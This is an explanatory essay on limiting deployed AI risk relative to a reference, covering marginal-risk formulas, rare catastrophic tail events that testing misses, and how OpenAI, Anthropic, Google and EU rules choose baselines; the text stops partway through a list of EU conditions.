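# Limiting the risk of deployed AI relative to a reference, and the rare events such limits miss

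## What it means to limit risk against a reference

A relative risk limit lets a developer release or run an AI system if it is no riskier, or only slightly riskier, than a named alternative. The alternative might be a human doing the same job, last year's model, a rival company's model, or the world as it stood before modern AI. An absolute limit instead caps the harm itself, whatever anyone else is doing. Relative limits have been used for railways and self-driving cars, and since 2023 they have also appeared in AI companies' safety frameworks, the published rules that set out which safeguards each capability requires before deployment.

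### Terms and the two basic limits

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Absolute risk is the total risk from a system. Marginal risk is the difference between that total and the risk in some other case. That other case is the reference, which many authors call the "baseline".

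Risk has two parts, how likely a harm is and how large it is. The simplest way to turn them into one number is expected harm: multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its cost, then add up the results. Writing R for that number, the first basic limit caps a difference:

R(new) − R(ref) ≤ m

The second caps a ratio:

R(new) / R(ref) ≤ k

The margin is how much riskier the new system may be than its reference, and the permitted band is the set of systems within that margin. When m = 0 and k = 1, the two limits are the same, and the new system must be no riskier than the old one. If m is negative or k is below 1, the new system must be less risky than the old one.

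With any other margin, the two limits can allow very different risks. Suppose the reference causes a serious error in 1% of cases. A ratio limit of k = 1.1 allows the new system 1.1%, and so does a difference limit of m = 0.1 percentage points. If the reference's error rate is instead 0.01%, the ratio limit allows 0.011%, while the difference limit allows 0.11%, eleven times the reference's rate. A ratio limit is equivalent to a difference limit with m = (k − 1) × R(ref), so it allows a larger absolute increase in risk when the reference is more dangerous.

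A ratio limit also fails when the reference carries no risk of the kind in question, because any risk is then infinitely larger. In an example from biosecurity, Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working with a virus may add fairly little risk if several already do, but work on a novel pathogen creates a risk that did not exist before.

Neither formula sets an absolute limit on the total harm the new system may do. The difference limit allows any risk up to R(ref) + m, so the maximum is unknown if R(ref) is unknown.

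A single number can also hide trade-offs. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO, uses the same subtraction for marginal risk but treats R as a list of nine separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any quantity in the comparison and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, the two are incomparable until further tests or assumptions settle which is better.

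A tail event is an outcome so rare that ordinary testing seldom reveals it, but so harmful that it can still account for most of the expected harm.

### The references in use

Five kinds of reference are in circulation.

- Human performance. Self-driving cars are the usual case. A car has a "positive risk balance", in the definition given in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), if its risk of injuries and deaths is lower than that of a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver.
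- The world at an earlier date. According to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before adding safeguards.
- The developer's own previous model. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set the new version beside the earlier one.
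- A competitor's model. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause may not last in that form: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.
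- A trusted policy, meaning a way of acting, human or machine, on which people already rely. Chen and colleagues describe an organisation in which two people score every application and a third steps in when the scores differ by more than a set amount. The organisation wants to know whether replacing one of the two scorers with a language model would make the process riskier.

The same kind of reference can give different numbers. "As safe as a human driver" could mean all drivers or only unimpaired ones, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against simply using a national fatality rate when the car will run only on certain roads in certain conditions. The required margin can be just as unclear. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that German rules imply two criteria, being statistically as good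 as human drivers and being better than them. In the notation above, the first sets m at zero and the second sets it below zero.

A reference can be fixed, such as the technology of 2023, or it can change with every model release, such as the riskiest model on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* bases its main distinction on this difference. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used, so a phrase such as "no significant marginal risk" can describe two quite different findings.

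Even the human reference can change. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could change as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases. This proposal limits capability rather than risk, but it also sets the limit relative to a reference.

### Why comparison appeals

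Limiting risk against a reference is attractive mainly because absolute probabilities of catastrophe are very hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues say this is because such outcomes are rare and depend on context, and there is little empirical evidence about them. Nuclear engineers can often start from historical failure rates for components. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, these often come from consulting experts. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for risks of low probability and high severity, and add that researchers have hardly explored how far expert judgement can replace the missing data.

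Comparing a model's risk with that of a reference avoids the need to estimate some quantities that are poorly known. Let the yearly harm from attackers who use a model be a × s × d, where a is the number of attempts, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, and d is the damage from a success. Nobody has good figures for a or d for a biological attack, but both cancel in the ratio of the two risks, leaving s(new) / s(ref). Researchers can try to estimate this ratio by giving one group of volunteers the new model and another group the reference tools, and comparing how well they do on harmless stand-in tasks.

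In the ratio of the two risks, a and d cancel only if they are the same in both cases. If a model is easier to use, people who would otherwise never have tried may do so, and then the ratio of success rates understates the ratio of risks. The difference between the two risks still contains a and d, so a limit on the difference with a margin stated in units of harm still requires these missing figures.

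Outside the catastrophic cases, Chen and colleagues list four reasons why evaluators often cannot check a system's decisions against the truth. The truth may be unknowable, as when a court cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done on bail. It may become known only years later, it may cost too much to establish, or an organisation may decline to collect it. They propose comparing the new system with the old on properties that anyone can observe, such as how consistent its outputs are when the same question is worded differently. These properties are proxies for correctness, since a system can give the same wrong answer each time.

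Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely measure the risk of the existing process used as the reference. They accept it as carrying "acceptable risk" because it matches established practice or has not yet caused a major failure. If the old process carries a serious hazard that has not yet caused harm, the new system may carry the same hazard and still comply with the relative limit.

### An older root in rail safety

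European transport regulation calls this idea GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In 2009 a European Common Safety Method formally adopted the principle for rail. According to Global Railway Review, member countries must assess a significant change by applying codes of practice or by comparing the new system with an equivalent reference system under GAMAB. If neither is possible, they must estimate the risk explicitly. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014), writing from the rail arm of Lloyd's Register, points out that the method assumes the present situation is safe. He thought this was true of Western European railways because serious accidents there were very rare.

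### An example with two kinds of failure

The "globally" in GAMAB suggests a judgement on the whole system rather than on each part. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle from established risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an increase in one risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. This is reasonable when the assessor can see both the increase and the reduction, which may not be the case when one of them involves a tail event.

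Take a system that carries out one task at a time and can fail in two ways. An ordinary failure costs 1 unit. A catastrophe costs 1 million units. The reference has an ordinary failure once in 1,000 tasks and a catastrophe once in 10 million. Its expected harm per task is therefore

(0.001 × 1) + (0.0000001 × 1,000,000) = 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101

About 99% of that figure comes from an event that most people who work with the system will never see. A new system that halves the rate of ordinary failures but doubles the rate of catastrophes has an expected harm of 0.0005 + 0.2 = 0.2005, nearly twice the earlier figure.

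| | Reference | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 2,000 tasks |
| Catastrophes | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 in 5 million tasks |
| Expected harm per task from ordinary failures | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Expected harm per task from catastrophes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total expected harm per task | 0.101 | 0.2005 |
| Ordinary failures expected in a test of 100,000 tasks | 100 | 50 |
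| Catastrophes expected in the same test | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose an evaluator runs both systems through 100,000 tasks. The reference will fail about 100 times, give or take 10, and the new system about 50 times, give or take 7, a gap too large to be explained by chance. There is about a 97% chance that neither system causes a catastrophe during the test. So the evaluator will very likely find that the new system does about half the harm of the reference, when it actually does about 1.99 times as much, and will pass it under any limit that requires it to be no worse.

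The evaluator ran the test correctly, but it was too short. It would need many millions of tasks to produce enough catastrophes to compare. Van Veen similarly doubted that testing trains would reveal a failure with a rate of one in a million or one in ten million. If the system handles 10,000 tasks a day in operation, the whole test amounts to ten days of use. But over longer use, the reference will produce a catastrophe every 1,000 days on average, and the new system will produce one every 500.

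The size of the hidden loss depends on how much harm a catastrophe is assumed to cause. Per task, the new system causes 0.0005 fewer units of ordinary harm but adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe. The two balance if a catastrophe causes 5,000 units of harm. Below that figure the new system is safer, and at 1 million units the added expected harm is 200 times the reduction in ordinary harm. So even an assessor who knew both rates exactly would still need to judge how bad a catastrophe would be to say which system carries more risk.

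One response is to apply the limit to each kind of harm separately, so that a reduction in one can't offset an increase in another. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends something close to this for cars, counting major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage as well as deaths. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, the two systems in the example would be incomparable, which is a fairer verdict than "twice as safe". But the assessor can reach that verdict only by knowing that the catastrophe rate has doubled, which the test does not reveal. The margin also matters, because a limit of k = 2 on expected harm would let the new system through even if the assessor knew every number in the table.

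People disagree about whether to set such limits by comparing a system with what is already available, comparing it with a fixed point in the past, tying it to the actions or recorded data of a trusted policy, or dropping the reference and capping absolute risk. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a comparison can detect tail events, whether choosing the best-scoring option within the permitted band makes those events more likely, and whether small permitted increases add up to a large one.

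## The case for comparing with what is already available

One option is to compare a new system with what people can already get, including the riskiest AI models on the market. One argument for this is that a safeguard prevents no harm if a malicious user can find the same help elsewhere. Another is that a careful developer that stops on its own may leave the lead to less careful ones.

### How much a safeguard can prevent

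Imagine attackers trying to break into company networks. With the best tools already available, an attempt succeeds with probability s(old). With a new model that has no safeguards, it succeeds with probability s(new). As before, a is the number of attempts a year and d the damage from a success. If everyone picks the tool that works better, releasing the new model adds expected harm of

a × d × max(0, s(new) − s(old))

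Safeguards on a new model can prevent only the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow, because an attacker whom the model refuses can go back to those tools. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year. With the existing tools, 2% succeed, and with the new model, 3% would. Perfect safeguards would cut the number of successful attacks from 30 to 20. If the new model also gave a 2% success rate, perfect safeguards would prevent no successful attacks but would still get in the way of legitimate users.

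The formula assumes the old tools are a full substitute, meaning that attackers know about them, can afford them and find them as easy to use. It also assumes the tools don't work better together. If an older model is good at planning an attack and the new one is good at writing the code, an attacker with both may do better than s(new).

The result also depends on what other developers do. Suppose two companies each release a model with a 3% success rate. If only one adds safeguards, attackers use the other model and 30 attacks a year still succeed. If both add them, 20 succeed. This is a collective action problem, because each company can truthfully claim that its own safeguards would prevent nothing while the other has none, even though safeguards at both would prevent 10 successful attacks a year.

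Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), extends the argument from single safeguards to competition between developers. Anthropic reasons that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

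The argument treats rivals' behaviour as more or less fixed, but there is some evidence that a developer can influence it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI blog post, Williams and Freund point out that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on those frameworks. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have credibly signalled serious risk and could have pushed others to act. If so, a developer that treats its rivals' risk as given is ignoring its own influence on that risk.

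### The framework from the debate on open models

The best-known version of this argument comes from a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. After release, the developer can't recall the weights or monitor their use, and users can train away the built-in restrictions. In early 2024, while the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report on the benefits and risks of such models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging them by marginal risk, the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or with existing technology such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it.

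1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how it would work, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much of this harm already happens without open models?
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, and an email filter may catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
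5. Judge how easily people can defend against whatever is new, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was the automated search for weaknesses in software. Attackers already had tools for this, some of them free, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The researchers judged the marginal risk low, on the assumption that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Their judgment applied to the models of February 2024, so anyone relying on it later needs to check that the assumption still holds.

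The second case was sexualised images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make them, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already generated more than 100,000. But users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, people with no expertise could then use the adapted models, and many of the models could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. A comparison with what is already available can therefore count against a release even when the harm is old.

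They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those studies were not necessarily flawed, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk to society. The gaps did not show that the risk was low, either. How missing evidence affects a decision depends on who has to prove what. It favours release if a government must show extra risk before restricting a model, but it favours waiting if a developer must show that the extra risk is small.

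Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their framework as a complete rule for releasing models. They noted that it has no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit and that it omits dangers nobody has thought of yet. They also excluded scenarios in which AI systems take over. They left the choice of reference open, allowing comparisons with the status quo, a more restricted release, or a hypothetical situation. Developers introduced the narrower practice of comparing a model mainly with rival AI models.

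### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions about the larger one. The first was whether a skilled attacker could adapt it to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards before deployment. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the second question is about marginal risk, because its answer depends on what other developers have already released.

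To answer them, OpenAI made unreleased versions of the model that were as capable as possible in each field. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. One reference was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High. On OpenAI's biology tests, the adapted model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It scored no better than o3 on any cybersecurity test, and on the hardest of these, attacks on simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adapted versions had not reached High.

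The comparison with other open models was closer. The adapted model was generally the most capable in biology, and on one new test its lead was statistically significant. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. But on most tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unadapted gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

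The reference changed while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out. It reported that these two were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. So the marginal risk of gpt-oss fell partly because other companies released new models during testing, with no change to gpt-oss itself.

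OpenAI also found that no single open model was consistently the best. If an assessor uses the strongest open model on each test as the reference, the reference is in effect a combined model that nobody has built. This is reasonable when an attacker can switch between models, but it sets the reference too high when the attacker needs one model to be good at everything.

OpenAI did not adapt the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss, so it underestimated their worst case and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The results were also uncertain. Wallace and colleagues warn that some margins of error were several points wide, about as large as some of the differences they were measuring. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, and they did not capture how easy each model was to adapt or run. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations.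 OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. The same fact can also be a reason to pay more attention to absolute risk, since a developer that later finds it underestimated the danger can't withdraw the model. They recommend considering both, in case a series of releases reaches High or Critical capability in small steps.

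The gpt-oss decision was a fairly easy case for this view, because OpenAI had also concluded that the model was below the company's own threshold. The harder case is when a developer wants to release a model above the threshold with weaker safeguards because a rival has already done so.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause for this situation. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability counts as High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it opens up new routes.

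The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not have comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. That rules out acting on a rumour, but it may be hard to do, since an outside company sees only part of a rival's safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

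- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

The first condition is a difference limit whose reference includes the rival's model, and it gives no number for the margin. The more harm the rival's model already makes possible, the less OpenAI's own change is likely to add. The last condition is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls a race to the bottom on safety. It stops OpenAI from using weaker safeguards than the rival, but the minimum it sets is only as high as the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard meets this condition, and most of the protection has to come from the limit on overall risk.

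OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary deployment decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a deployment are sufficient, the factors OpenAI lists include "baseline risk from other deployments", the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards. The framework does not repeat the competitor clause's three conditions for these decisions, so a rival's release could affect a close decision without any public acknowledgement.

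OpenAI, however, uses a fixed reference, the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a model counts as High in biology. Anthropic similarly refers to the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both companies measure dangerous capability against the tools of a fixed date, but let rivals' current models influence how they respond to it.

OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the earlier framework, which OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop. The new document's written rules on accepting risk are stricter. Under them, if the risk left after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk, with no exception for what a rival has done. The competitor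 clause remains in the 2025 text of the older framework, which OpenAI was reportedly rewriting in August 2026.

### From a footnote to a policy at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy began with a much narrower exception, which Williams and Freund trace to the first version, of September 2023. That version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

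By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception was in a footnote to the rule on changing the policy. If another developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, on the ground that its own models would add little risk. OpenAI has to assess whether the added risk is small, whereas Anthropic assumed in the footnote that it would be. The footnote also did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the other developer. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

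In the main text of version 2.2, Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the recommendations on its own. Its own plans include a commitment to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of models for biological and chemical weapons. At the highest research-automation threshold, Anthropic used to require security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. It now recommends that security to the industry instead.

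Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result once everyone's behaviour is known. Until then, the new policy favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured stronger safeguards.

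In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Under version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, each report must assess the absolute risk remaining from every threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic can therefore report both that a model's risk is high and that its own share of that risk is small.

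If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because the marginal risk it adds is small, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a report. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve the report. The policy does not define "a major role", so a decision could rest partly on marginal risk, and require the extra disclosures, without needing the Board's approval.

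| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rival has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk for the world | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk |
| Limit on added risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None stated; the footnote assumes a small increase | None stated; Anthropic must explain why benefits justify the risk |
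| Position relative to the rival | Must stay more protective | None stated | Must match or exceed rivals in one scenario |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | Acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI | Risk Report with four extra subjects |

### When rivals' conduct makes the rules stricter

A reference that includes competitors can also raise a developer's obligations. In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic lists three situations in which it must do more because of its competitors' position.

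If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release.

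The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. If three companies have such models, two of them careful and one careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The collective action argument describes this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not committed to pausing. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

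Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for the Centre, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They expect a report admitting high risk to cause less public reaction than a broken promise would have. But they also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they note that its existing safeguards stayed in place.

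Their main argument in favour is that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and used the exception when necessary, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The old thresholds created a similar temptation, because admitting that a model had crossed one could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

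Removing the commitment weakens the incentive to understate absolute risk, but the incentive to understate marginal risk remains, since a decision to go ahead may now openly depend on it. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need, or when the Trust requests one. But relying on marginal risk does not by itself require Anthropic to have an outsider check the comparison.

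## The case for a reference that does not move

When a developer compares its new model with rival models, the reference level of risk can rise with every release. Several researchers argue that developers should instead compare each model with the same fixed reference and state what that reference is. Such a limit is still relative, but it measures how far risk has moved from a known starting point.

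### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the two baselines to choose from, a pre-AI baseline without modern AI systems and a post-AI baseline with the riskiest models already available.

Suppose 2% of attempts to break into company networks succeed with the tools of 2023, 2.9% with the best model now on the market, and 3% with a new model. The new model adds 1 percentage point to the pre-AI baseline, a 50% increase, and 0.1 points to the post-AI baseline. The first figure shows how much attackers would have gained since 2023, and the second shows how much they would gain from this release.

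The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey of its members' policies illustrates the inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found.

| Developer | What it compares with | Are current AI models included? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, when assessing risk before safeguards | No |
| OpenAI | A rival's system, when adjusting its safeguards | Yes |
| Google | "Other widely available models", when adjusting security levels | Yes |
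| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open models | Yes |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Yes |
| Amazon | "Other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear |

Google has since moved further towards a post-AI baseline. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of its framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

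Alaga and Chen worry that, as developers shift to post-AI baselines, each model may look safe enough while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues share this concern and note that most mature safety-critical industries judge acceptable risk against a stable baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially criticizes developers that justify one open-weight release by comparing it with their last. But it accepts that comparing a new model with others on the market can help assess that release's marginal risk.

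Even a company that wants to state its reference has to decide which AI systems, if any, to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses whether the reference should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. If its own models count, a company can raise the reference by releasing one. The paper also discusses whether to include systems that competitors are expected to build. If every company counted these, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

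Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first two steps would make the increase visible, but only the third would reduce it, and that step requires developers to have some idea of how much total risk is too much.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar choice. Under "static historical standards", a developer sets its risk thresholds at one point in time and never adjusts them. Under "marginal risk assessments", it considers what its model adds to what is already possible. The labels are a little confusing, because a comparison with 2023 also measures marginal risk.

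According to the Forum, static standards give developers consistency and a clear benchmark, while moving ones let them respond to changing threats. It also sees two dangers in a moving reference. One is "risk creep", the gradual accumulation of risk that worries Alaga and Chen. The other is a sudden rise in risk. If a careless company releases a model with a 6% success rate in the example above, every other company can release an equally dangerous model and report no marginal risk.

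The Forum calls the choice an open question. As one approach, it suggests that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would hold safeguards steady, but risk could still rise as models became more capable.

### What exactly stays fixed

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a reference tied to a date. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, and the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind perhaps a few hundred such specialists, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A footnote explains "otherwise" with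 the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Without that footnote, the threshold might stop working after the first model crossed it. Suppose one model can replace the specialist, and a year later a second model can too. On a strict reading, the second model would not cross the threshold, because a team without it could use the first model instead of the specialist. With 2023 as the reference, both models cross it.

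The date applies only to the threshold. For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause such harm by using or stealing the model. Anthropic gives no date for that comparison, so a developer could take it to mean more likely than in 2023 or more likely than today.

"A world without AI" can also mean two things, and Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research uses both. A model can cross this threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly gain would become an 81-fold gain.

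Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would now have slowed to threefold, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. The pace is then the same as in the past but double what it would be without AI, since threefold annual progress takes two years to reach ninefold. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

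The same ambiguity affects tests of misuse. Suppose attackers using the tools of 2023 succeeded 2% of the time that year, but better defences have since cut the success rate of those tools to 1%. With a new model, attackers succeed 2% of the time today. That is no higher than the rate recorded in 2023, but it is double what the old tools achieve against today's defences. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the model should therefore keep the old tools and retest them against today's defences. The recorded rate is still useful for judging whether the public is at greater risk than it was in 2023.

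Researchers who quantify AI risk already use references without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every step of a harmful scenario as it would unfold without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert feedback. It then estimates how much risk language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. It compares a world without significant use of AI to one in which every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully.

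A pre-AI baseline suits this work because researchers can consult records of the world before modern AI. It doesn't help in the same way with loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that such scenarios have no pre-AI baseline. If R(ref) is zero, R(new) − R(ref) is just R(new), so the evaluator has to estimate absolute risk.

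California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, limits which sources can serve as a reference. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes certain information that is already available from sources other than foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. This reference can still change as people publish new material, but a developer can't rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help a developer whose model carried out an attack itself. Anthropic does not use the statutory definition in its own policy, where "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning, and deals with the law in separate compliance documents.

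### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains a detailed rule for comparing a new model with a particular older one. The Chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

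Under the Chapter, a developer can skip some checks if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It must make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
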